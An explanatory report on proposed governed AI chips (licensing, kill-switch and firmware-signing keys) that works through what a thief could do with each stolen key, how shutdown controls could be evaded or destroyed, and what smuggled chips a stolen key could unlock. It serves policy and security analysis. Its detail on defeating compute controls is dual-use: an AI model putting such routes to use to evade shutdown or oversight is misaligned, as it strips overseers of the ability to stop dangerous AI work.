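# Stolen AI chip licensing keys and stolen disablement keys: what each thief gains and who is harmed

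## How a cryptographic key could control an AI chip

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. In recent years, researchers and policy institutes have proposed chips that would obey signed messages from an outside authority, such as a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states. The authority would sign the messages with a cryptographic key, which is a long secret number. A chip whose operation depends on such a key is called a governed chip.

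A cryptographic key could control an AI chip in two ways. A licensing key signs the licences a chip needs to keep working, so a thief who stole it could run chips without permission or sell that ability to others. A disablement key authenticates an order that makes a working chip stop or slow down. A thief could use it to halt other people's chips, or demand payment for leaving them alone. What each thief gains and who is harmed depend first on how a key can control a chip remotely.

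### Private keys, public keys and signatures

A digital signature depends on two numbers that a computer generates as a pair. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the signer uses the message and the private key to calculate a signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a second calculation to check whether the signature fits the message, but this doesn't help them forge one.

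RSA, a signature scheme from 1977, uses one key to sign messages and another to check signatures, as an example with small numbers shows. Multiplying two primes, 3 and 11, gives 33. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. If somebody attaches the same signature to the message "5", the check still returns 4, so the forgery fails.

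The signer got the 7 from the two primes. Subtract one from each and multiply, (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then look for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20 once you have multiplied it by 3. Somebody who knows only the public key would have to split 33 into its factors first. With 33 that is trivial, but real keys use products of more than 600 digits, and the security of the scheme rests on how hard those are to factor. (Real systems also sign a short digest of the message instead of the message itself, and many use other mathematics. The asymmetry is the same.)

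A chip can check that a licence is genuine without storing a secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence provider that signs each licence with its private key, while every chip carries the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify. If the chips used a shared password instead, each would need to store something secret to compare it against, and an owner who extracted the password from one chip could unlock all the others. Extracting the public key doesn't help an owner, because it can't be used to sign licences. The memory still has to resist tampering, because an owner who replaced the public key with their own could sign their own licences.

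The arrangement also concentrates the risk in the private key. A million chips can safely carry the public key, but the private key has to stay secret for as long as those chips are in service. Anyone with a stolen copy can produce signatures that the chips cannot distinguish from the authority's.

### Default-off and default-on chips

An authority can use signed messages to control a chip in two ways. A default-off chip stops unless it keeps receiving licences, an arrangement engineers call a dead-man's switch. A default-on chip runs until it receives an authenticated command to stop.

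Most of the detailed proposals are for default-off chips and date from 2024. In January of that year the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed what it called operating licences. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module and need a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module would block any chip without an up-to-date licence, much as some software stops working when its subscription lapses.

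Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, proposed licensing in the same year, using a mechanism with three parts. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip once it reaches the licensed amount, much like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip's meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. O'Gara and colleagues report that James Petrie, who worked out a specific version in 2024, preferred clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track, harder to tamper with than some alternatives, and a decent proxy for the computation used to train a model.

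Intel already had a similar scheme, On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of its chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) noted that some firms' operating licences allow them to deactivate chip features remotely. These commercial versions lack protection against an owner determined to defeat them. A regulator has to worry about a foreign government attacking the chip in a laboratory, which a company selling feature upgrades usually does not. CNAS's January report estimated that closing this gap would take the leading firms between eighteen months and four years of serious engineering.

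Export control was the most immediate purpose. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. CNAS's later paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A paper export licence can't control chips once they have been smuggled, but an operating licence would still limit their use because they would eventually need a new one.

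For smuggled hardware, default-off is a much stronger design than default-on. Suppose 1,000,000 governed chips are in lawful use and another 100,000 have been diverted, meaning stolen, smuggled or resold to a buyer who may not have them. If the chips are default-off, the authority has to know which 100,000 were diverted, but it does not have to find them. It stops signing licences for them, and they stop working when their existing licences run out. If the chips are default-on, the authority has to get a stop command through to each of the 100,000, and the people holding them can prevent this by keeping them off the network.

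Licences could also restrain dangerous training. O'Gara and colleagues envisage future governments that consider AI development risky enough to license the use of the chips themselves, or states that have agreed limits and want some assurance that the other side is keeping to them. Since a licence can cover a fixed amount of computation, an authority could decline to sign for more until a developer had passed a safety test. CNAS adds that, because owners must keep renewing their licences, the authority could also require them to install security patches.

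A default-on chip seems best suited to emergency shutdown. The owner can use it for years without interruption, and the authority can disable it with a single command if an AI system gets out of control. Default-off chips can also serve this purpose, but they stop only when their licences expire. A chip with a new thirty-day licence could run for another thirty days after the authority stops signing. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make every lawful owner more dependent on a steady supply of signatures. If the authority's own systems go down, default-on chips keep running, while all default-off chips eventually stop, including those whose owners did nothing wrong.

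### Availability, and who controls it

Both keys affect availability, specifically the owner's ability to run computations when they want to. Availability is one of three properties that security engineers try to protect, which Dalrymple (2025) defines in *flexHEG*, a talk on what governed hardware would have to guarantee. Confidentiality means that no one can read your data, integrity means that no one can tamper with it, and availability means that no one can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

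David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, proposed dividing these security properties between the owner and the authority. The owner should be able to rely on the chip's confidentiality and integrity regardless of later firmware updates, so that no authority can use the hardware for covert surveillance. The authority should be able to rely on the chip's availability controls. If its policy forbids a computation, the chip should not run it whatever the owner tries, even with covert help from a foreign government. An owner can always cut the chip open, but doing so should "brick" it, leaving it unable to compute and with no recoverable data.

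CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that let officials access private data, as the example to avoid. Clipper took confidentiality away from the owner, while a licensing or disablement scheme that respects Dalrymple's division takes away only some availability. A thief who steals the authority's key to such a scheme should therefore gain the authority's power over availability, but not access to anyone's model or training data. But if the same key could also install new firmware, the thief might be able to rewrite the protections for confidentiality and integrity as well.

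Dalrymple also put limits on the authority. A chip should restrict availability only under policies that the authority has openly disclosed, so that the authority cannot secretly shut down somebody's operation. Policies should still be quick to change, perhaps every ten minutes, so that the mechanism can be used in an AI emergency. Chips in isolated data centres could receive the signed updates by broadcast, through a one-way link that only lets data in. In the talk, Dalrymple left open what a chip should do when an update fails to arrive, which determines whether the scheme is default-off or default-on.

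The disclosure rule suits an honest authority, but it is less clear how much the rule would restrain a thief, who has no reputation to protect and no reason to publish anything. The rule would help much more if the chip could check that a policy had been published before obeying it than if disclosure were only a promise.

Dalrymple also advised building in support for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, because chips might need it within their working life. If the authority used RSA, an attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate its private key from the public key stored on every chip, without having to steal it.

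### What exists at the end of 2026

Operating licences for AI chips are still proposals and prototypes. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, says its products contain no kill switch and opposes adding one. Regulators therefore hold no licensing or disablement key that a thief could steal, but manufacturers hold firmware-signing keys, which make a chip accept new low-level software.

The legislation closest to passing in the United States, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In late June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.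 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The term "mechanism" covers on-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by ping.

In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the reply to estimate how far away the chip is. The chip signs its reply, so in this case the secret key is stored in the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that someone who extracted the key could load it into another chip and fake a location. The thief could not use it to start or stop any chip.

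The June text states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip restrict itself in forbidden locations). An operating licence that throttles an unlicensed chip seems to fall under the same wording. The clause does not forbid such mechanisms, however, and a neighbouring clause preserves any other enforcement powers the department has. The text also orders a later study of possible enhancements, which must cover ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, ways to prevent others from disabling them, and whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities. The text does not cover chips inside the United States.

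The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the defence bill, the NDAA. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of it, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures, including the Act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described this as the last approval needed and expected the final text within days. The June wording on kill switches is a guide to the Act, but it is not yet law and negotiators may have changed it.

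Nvidia has meanwhile decided on its own to require another location check from some customers. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

A US bill from July 2026 on shutting down AI models would work through orders to companies, whose staff would have to carry them out. Unlike chip disablement, it would create no key that controls a chip, so a key thief would have nothing to steal.

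Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. Foster has not published a design. If the licences took the cryptographic form that CNAS and RAND described, someone would have to hold the key that signs them.

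## What each stolen key lets a thief do to a chip

What a thief could do with a copy of that key depends on what a chip does after it checks a signature. Three published designs, two for licences and one for a command that stops a chip, describe this in enough detail to follow step by step.

### A licence that the firmware checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed the simplest design, a licensing scheme that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update, even to chips it has already sold. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a fairly robust version in six months. Nvidia's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features: it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, rejects versions older than a set minimum, and has some memory that an owner can't easily alter.

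A licence in this scheme is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The authority signs the whole file. In Petrie's example, the allowance is 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence and runs four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance of clock cycles must be reasonable, which rules out negative numbers. The signature must verify against the authority's public key. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, ideally in fuses that can be blown but never restored. The chip then adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter drops by one each clock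 cycle, and at zero the chip halts until it finds another licence.

O'Gara and colleagues explain that most of these checks guard against a particular fraud. The signature prevents owners from writing their own licences, the licence number prevents them from using a licence twice, and the device ID prevents them from using one licence on a thousand chips. A thief who has the private key can defeat all three protections by filling in the licence number and device ID before signing.

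A thief with a copy of the key can license any chip of this type for as long as they like. They can prepare the licences in advance and hand them over as files. In the invented example of 1,000,000 governed chips in lawful use and 100,000 diverted ones, the thief could set all the diverted chips running again, or sell that ability to whoever has them.

A thief with the licensing key can do very little to the million lawful chips. The scheme has no "stop" message, and a licence can only add to a chip's meter because its allowance cannot be negative. The authority still has a copy of the key, so lawful owners keep receiving genuine licences. A forged licence has no effect until someone loads it onto a chip. The holder of a diverted chip will gladly do so, but a lawful owner has no reason to load a file from a stranger.

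The authority can no longer withhold licences to block the use of a chip if the chip's holder can get forged ones. Stealing the licensing key therefore weakens the authority's power to forbid use, but it doesn't give the thief that power.

### Thousands of switches inside one chip

A check in firmware gives a skilled attacker with laboratory equipment a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building the check into the chip's circuits and repeating it thousands of times. Each "security block" would control a small, essential part of the chip, such as a piece of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

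Each block works independently. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer built into the circuit, and raises its allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

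The random number does the job that the record of used licences did in the 2024 design. An old licence doesn't fit a new number, so a block can forget what it has accepted, provided that the numbers practically never repeat. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. (Those assumptions give about 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion in the paper, so the chance is ten times smaller still.)

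Here too, a thief with a copy of the licensing key can run any chip that accepts it. But they can't prepare licences in advance, because each one must be made for a number that the block has just generated. The thief would have to either run a signing service for as long as the chips were in use, which investigators could look for, or hand over the key and lose control of who uses it. As in the 2024 design, no message can stop a block. An invalid licence leaves the block's allowance unchanged.

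The two designs differ more in what the authority can do after a theft. In the 2024 design, the authority's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update. Lawful owners would probably install the update, but people using forged licences would avoid it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, which protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from replacing it. Those chips will therefore accept the stolen key's signatures for as long as they are in use. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, so that one theft affects only one batch.

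### Copying a key and destroying it

A table in Petrie's 2025 paper lists theft and deletion of the licensing key as separate attacks on the authority's systems. An attacker who copies the key can produce unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch completely, while one who destroys every copy permanently disables the chips. News reports might call either attack a compromised key.

A thief who copies a licensing key can sign licences for chips but can't use the key to stop one. Under licensing, a chip stops when nobody signs a licence for it, and the authority can still sign because it keeps its own copy of the key. This limit is easy to miss because "theft" usually means that the victim no longer has the thing, as with a stolen car.

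To stop chips from running, an attacker has to stop the signatures. One way is to destroy the key and all its backups. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several parts of the world and using hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without releasing the key. If an attacker still destroyed every copy, chips of the 2024 type would stop when their stored licences ran out, and the manufacturer could revive them with an update containing a new public key. Chips of the 2025 type would stop for good. In the invented example, that would be all 1,000,000 lawful chips, while the holders of the 100,000 diverted chips would lose nothing because those chips had no licences.

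Backups make the key harder to destroy but easier to copy, since a thief could take it from any of them. In the worst case, a thief would copy the key and then destroy every other copy. The thief would then be the only person able to sign, and could license chips or refuse to. But destroying every other copy is much harder than stealing one, and the attempt fails if a single backup survives.

An attacker could also try to make the lawful key holders refuse to sign licences, which wouldn't require seeing the key. A government could order them to stop, or a blackmailer could threaten them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on how states could govern AI chips together, treats refusal as a possible feature. Each bloc of states could veto much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. According to the report, blocs probably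 wouldn't use the veto regularly, but having it would give states lagging in AI leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

The report also describes an arrangement in which a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of those states to refuse. A thief could then run a chip with just one state's key, but couldn't stop a chip even with all of them.

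Cutting the channel between the authority and the chips requires no key. Petrie lists this as a separate attack and suggests making licences last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. The 2024 design copes better with an outage because a chip can store several licences, which the 2025 design does not allow. In the 2025 design, a chip that loses power during an outage restarts with an allowance of zero and stays off until its random numbers reach the authority and licences reach the chip.

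Copying a key is also harder to notice than deleting one, because the original keeps working. The authority would discover a deletion the next time it tried to sign something. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that it is easy to prove that a key holder signed a firmware update, because the signature is the proof, but proving that they did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that contains the key. The same must hold for licences. Once a key has been copied, the thief has one of those devices, so the authority may be unable to show that a licence it never issued is a forgery.

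### A command that stops a chip

By contrast, a disablement key turns off a chip that otherwise runs. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, presents a default-on design of this kind and tests it on two GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip most AI developers use). Forzani wrote the circuit in the code engineers use to design chips, but did not manufacture it.

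In this design, a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message to stop the chip. A circuit on the chip watches data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. The circuit authenticates the message with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a replay counter, so that a recording of an old command has no effect. If both checks pass, the circuit disables the chip or slows it down. Authentication takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a millionth of a second at two billion cycles a second. Forzani confirmed that the circuit authenticated commands correctly and rejected replayed ones, and estimated that it would add less than one part in a million to a GPU's area.

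The monitor doesn't need a software interface on the chip to deliver the command. Forzani even hid the command in ordinary sentences, which a model had to process before the circuit could recognise it. A statistical test for unlikely wording could still pick out these sentences, and decoding the command left a recognisable pattern in the chip's activity.

A thief with a copy of the disablement key can stop or slow a lawful chip, as long as the command reaches it and the chip holds the matching secret. The authority cannot use its own copy of the key to prevent this beforehand, because a default-on chip runs without the authority's approval and one valid stop command is enough, whoever sends it. Under a licensing scheme, any holder of the key can keep a chip running, so the authority can still sign for lawful chips and keep them running, however many licences a thief has forged.

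Destroying a disablement key also has the opposite effect from destroying a licensing key. If the authority lost every copy of the disablement key, all the chips would keep working, including any it urgently wanted to stop, and owners might not notice the loss for years.

A thief could slow a chip without halting it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, look for ways to slow AI work by restricting parts of a chip's memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, they increased the delay of the L2 cache, a shared memory store, to eight times normal. This cut speed by 80% while a language model generated its answer piece by piece, but hardly affected speed while the model read the user's prompt. They prefer this sort of control to a full shutdown, which also interrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure.

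The scheme also requires cryptographic validation for any command from outside the chip, so it would need a key as well. A thief's attack might be harder to trace if it slowed chips instead of stopping them. An owner will suspect an attack if all the chips halt at once, but may spend some time looking for a fault if they run slowly and otherwise work normally.

### Keys that give both powers

A firmware-signing key gives a thief both the power to permit computing and the power to forbid it, which are otherwise separate, and possibly access to an owner's data as well. In the 2024 licensing design, the firmware file contains both the code that checks licences and the authority's public key. Somebody who can sign firmware can remove the check or substitute another public key, which lets chips run without the authority's permission. They can also sign firmware that stops a chip from computing.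 Petrie warns that a thief may not have to steal the key, because an employee could put a back door into a new firmware version and the manufacturer might sign it without noticing.

Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the rules for accepting later updates, including who must approve them. A thief with enough keys to approve one update could use it to shut out the original authority and take its place. To make that harder, and to prevent any one party from imposing "excessive restrictions", they propose k-of-n signing, in which any k of n key holders must sign an update before a chip accepts it.

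A stolen firmware-signing key is easier to use for freeing smuggled chips than for disabling lawful ones, because somebody has to install the firmware. A smuggler will willingly install a version that frees their chips, but few owners would knowingly install one that disables theirs. To disable lawful chips, the thief would have to deceive the owners or take over the system that delivers their updates.

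Moving the licence check into hardware limits what a thief can do with the firmware-signing key. In Petrie's 2025 design, neither the security blocks nor the public key they use depends on firmware, so new firmware can't license a chip. It can still stop one, because all chips need working firmware for other tasks. The stolen key would therefore work as a disablement key and little else. Petrie doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from the design.

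By contrast, firmware that expires gives its signers more of a licensing authority's powers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each update last, for example, three months, after which owners would have to install a new one. All the approving states would have to sign new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones, so no single state could threaten everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. If chips refuse to run on expired firmware, each extension is in effect a licence. A thief with enough keys to sign extensions could keep chips running under old rules, but couldn't stop the real signers from renewing them.

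Forzani's stop command works as a toggle, so one valid command switches a chip's computing off and another switches it back on. A thief with the key could therefore restart chips that the authority had stopped, as well as stop chips that should be running. The authority could reverse the thief's commands in the same way, so whoever got the last command through would control the chip. This probably favours the person who physically has it. A smuggler can restart a diverted chip and then cut it off from further commands, and a lawful owner can cut theirs off once the authority has restarted it.

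If a disablement command could only stop chips, a thief could not use it to restart any, and lawful owners might have to repair or replace every chip the thief stopped.

Licences can also impose some restrictions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could set a minimum firmware version, so owners would have to install new rules to keep their chips working. The more conditions a licence can impose, the more its signing key resembles a key for restricting chips. If a chip keeps an irreversible record of the licences it has used, a forged licence might even block genuine ones. This is an inference from the 2024 design, and Petrie does not discuss it. The main version of the 2025 design uses random numbers, which make such a record unnecessary.

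### Where a thief could find each secret

In both of Petrie's main designs, a thief can steal the licensing key only from the authority, because the chips contain only the matching public key.

The authority has to use the licensing key constantly. With a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, it would sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The 2024 design would need only about two signatures a second for a million chips with licences lasting just under six days. Even so, the key would have to be in service day and night, probably on machines that take requests from a network. A hardware security module should prevent anyone from copying the key, but an intruder who controlled the requests going into the module could still obtain signatures until somebody noticed.

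An authority might use a disablement key only in an emergency, so it could keep the key in a vault. Forzani's design loses some of this advantage because a monitor must be ready to send the disablement command at any time. The design also uses the same secret to create and check each command, so both the monitor and the chip need a copy.

If all of these chips contain the same secret, a thief could buy one, take as long as necessary to extract the secret in a laboratory, and then use it to stop all the others. If each chip has its own secret, the thief learns only how to stop a chip they already own. To stop other people's chips, they would have to steal the authority's list of secrets.

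A stop command could instead carry a public-key signature, as the licences in Petrie's designs do, and then the chips would hold nothing worth extracting. Forzani's choice may have kept the circuit smaller and faster, but it made the chips a second place to steal the key from.

Licensing schemes can also put secrets on chips. Petrie proposes adding other types of security block in case quantum computers or an unexpected discovery break the public-key method. One type shares a secret 256-bit key with the authority. Another uses no cryptography and stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also knows. Each licence for this second type must reveal 50 bits that the block picks at random. After about a hundred monthly licences, up to half of the secret bits would have been revealed, and an attacker who had kept every licence would need roughly 2²⁵ guesses to forge the next one, which would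 take about a year at one guess a second. A thief could therefore steal either type of secret from the authority or the chip, and could also collect part of the second type's secret from old licences.

Petrie recommends giving every block a different secret, so that reading one secret doesn't unlock many blocks. Mixing block types also limits the damage if the main licensing key is stolen. A thief with only that key could unlock the public-key blocks, but the other blocks would still halt the parts of the chip they control.

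The table shows what a thief can do with a copy of each key while the authority or manufacturer still has its own.

| Key | Can a copy make a barred chip run? | Can a copy stop a lawful chip? | If every copy disappears | Where a thief could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key, Petrie's 2024 design | Yes, with licences prepared in advance | No, unless a forged licence can shut out genuine ones | Chips stop when their licences run out; a firmware update could revive them | The authority |
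| Licensing key, Petrie's 2025 main design | Yes, with a new reply to each random number | No | Chips stop permanently | The authority |
| Disablement key, stop command only | No | Yes, if the command arrives | Chips keep running and nobody can stop them | The authority, and the chips if they share its secret |
| Disablement key, Forzani's toggle | Only if a command had stopped it | Yes, until another command restarts it | Running chips keep running; stopped chips stay stopped | The monitor and the chips |
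| Firmware-signing key, 2024 design | Yes | Yes, if someone installs the firmware | Chips keep running on existing firmware while licences arrive | The manufacturer |
| Firmware-signing key, 2025 main design | No | Yes, if someone installs the firmware | Chips keep running on existing firmware while licences arrive | The manufacturer |

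## What a thief gains from a stolen licensing key

A copied licensing key is worth nothing to someone with no chips to run. It makes governed chips compute, so the gain depends on how many barred chips the thief, or the thief's customers, physically hold. The million lawful chips in the invented example add nothing as long as their owners get all the genuine licences they want. For the diverted chips, the value is a simple product:

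value of the theft = diverted chips × value per chip-hour × hours until the key stops working

At $2 per chip per hour, the example's 100,000 diverted chips produce computing worth $4.8 million a day. If the key works for 180 days, that comes to $864 million, or $8,640 per chip. This is the most the theft could yield at that price, since it assumes that every chip is busy day and night and that forged licences reach all of them. Whoever runs the chips still has to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, and the thief has to share what is left with the people who hold the chips.

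### Real prices and real smuggling

The invented $2 is somewhat low for 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year rental contracts for an Nvidia H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rental prices rose over the year even as the price of tokens, the units AI companies bill by, plunged. The rise may be over, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late November.

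The number of diverted chips is much harder to estimate. The most thorough attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, put the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It counted the alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by how much each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

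Two of the known cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total of nearly 300,000. One is the case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported that federal prosecutors charged the company's cofounder in March 2026 with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme. The other is a gap that journalists found between the chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported and those in its data centres. If the missing Megaspeed chips are found in legitimate use, the total will fall by more than a third.

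The example's 100,000 chips are therefore fewer than the likely number of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025) researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, which happens to match the example, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The table applies the formula to these figures, using the mid-October transaction price for every row except the invented one.

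| Chips | Price per hour | Value per day | Value in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (invented example) | $2.00 | $4.8 million | $864 million |
| 100,000 | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $1.2 billion |
| 290,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, low) | $2.74 | $19 million | $3.4 billion |
| 660,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, central) | $2.74 | $43 million | $7.8 billion |
| 1.6 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, high) | $2.74 | $105 million | $18.9 billion |

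No thief could make the gains in the lower rows today, because the chips smuggled so far contain no licence check and run without a key. The estimates show how much hardware smugglers can move when it works on arrival. If chips stopped working soon after they went missing, smugglers would have less reason to move them and the number would presumably fall, but a stolen key would restore the incentive by keeping the chips running.

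Even with a stolen licensing key, somebody would still have to buy the chips under a false name and ship them. In a Florida case that Fortune described, prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. At $2 an hour each, 400 chips produce $19,200 a day, or about $3.5 million in 180 days. That is a decent return for a small gang, but only about 0.4% of the $864 million.

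### Running chips, selling licences or selling the key

A thief who already has barred chips can use a stolen key to run them. This is useful to almost no one except a government or a large company with a data centre. Petrie designed the 2025 off-switch mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend, which might try to unlock 10,000 chips or more by attacking the hardware. With a stolen key, such a project would not need to do laboratory work on every chip. Running 10,000 chips for 180 days would give it $86.4 million worth of computing at $2 per chip per hour.

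A thief without chips can sell licenses to people who have them, or buy locked chips cheaply, unlock them and resell them. Smuggled chips in China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI lists one broker, known as Mike, who handled 4,800 chips with a list price of about $180 million. Their resale price was about $230 million, or roughly $48,000 per chip. At that price, 100,000 unlocked chips would bring in $4.8 billion, over five times the value of 180 days of computing.

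A chip that earns $2 an hour takes more than two and a half years to earn $48,000, so an unlocked chip is worth that much only to a buyer who expects the key to work for years. A buyer who expects the key to last 180 days should pay at most $8,640 for the unlocking, minus the cost of power.

The thief can also sell licences alone, without storing or smuggling any chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence is tied to a single chip, so customers can't pass theirs on, and the thief can charge a rich customer more than a poor one.

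A thief who sells the key itself is paid only once but doesn't have to run a service. The thief can easily prove that the key is genuine by signing a licence for a chip the buyer names and letting the buyer see it start. The buyer cannot check whether the thief has kept a copy or sold others. Anyone with a copy can sell licences, and since signing costs almost nothing, competition would soon drive down the price of a licence. The best customer for the key is therefore someone who wants it for their own chips and doesn't care about the licence market, such as a state that already has many diverted chips.

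### What keeps the price down

Nobody will pay a thief more for computing than it costs to get the same computing elsewhere, most obviously from a chip with no licence check. Such a chip, bought for $48,000 and run for four years, costs about $1.37 an hour before electricity. A thief who charged much more than that for licences would lose any customer who could buy such a chip.

Ungoverned chips are plentiful, and O'Gara and colleagues warned in 2025 that manufacturers were producing them in growing quantities. Some may reach China legally. Under a January 2026 rule, the United States considers sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. If new chips eventually come with licence checks, the ungoverned stock will stop growing and start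 to age. Each year it would then do less to limit the price a thief could charge for a stolen key, because buyers who wanted the fastest chips would find only governed ones.

Rented cloud computing also limits the price. A company that can rent an H100 for $2.74 an hour has little reason to deal with a criminal. Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, but that changed on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new US rule requires an export licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls (BIS, 2026) said the rule aims to stop customers using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping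 chips.

The rule has opposing effects on the thief's income. Companies that can no longer rent abroad would pay more for an unlocked chip at home. But the rule also requires export licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for US companies, so smugglers should have fewer chips to divert. Smuggling through those countries is only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one of them, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

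### Buyers who depend on the thief

Someone who buys forged licences can use their chips only while the thief keeps signing new ones. Buyers depend on the thief most in Petrie's 2025 design, where nobody can prepare licences in advance. At two licences per block per day, they need new licences from the thief about every twelve hours, and again after every power cut.

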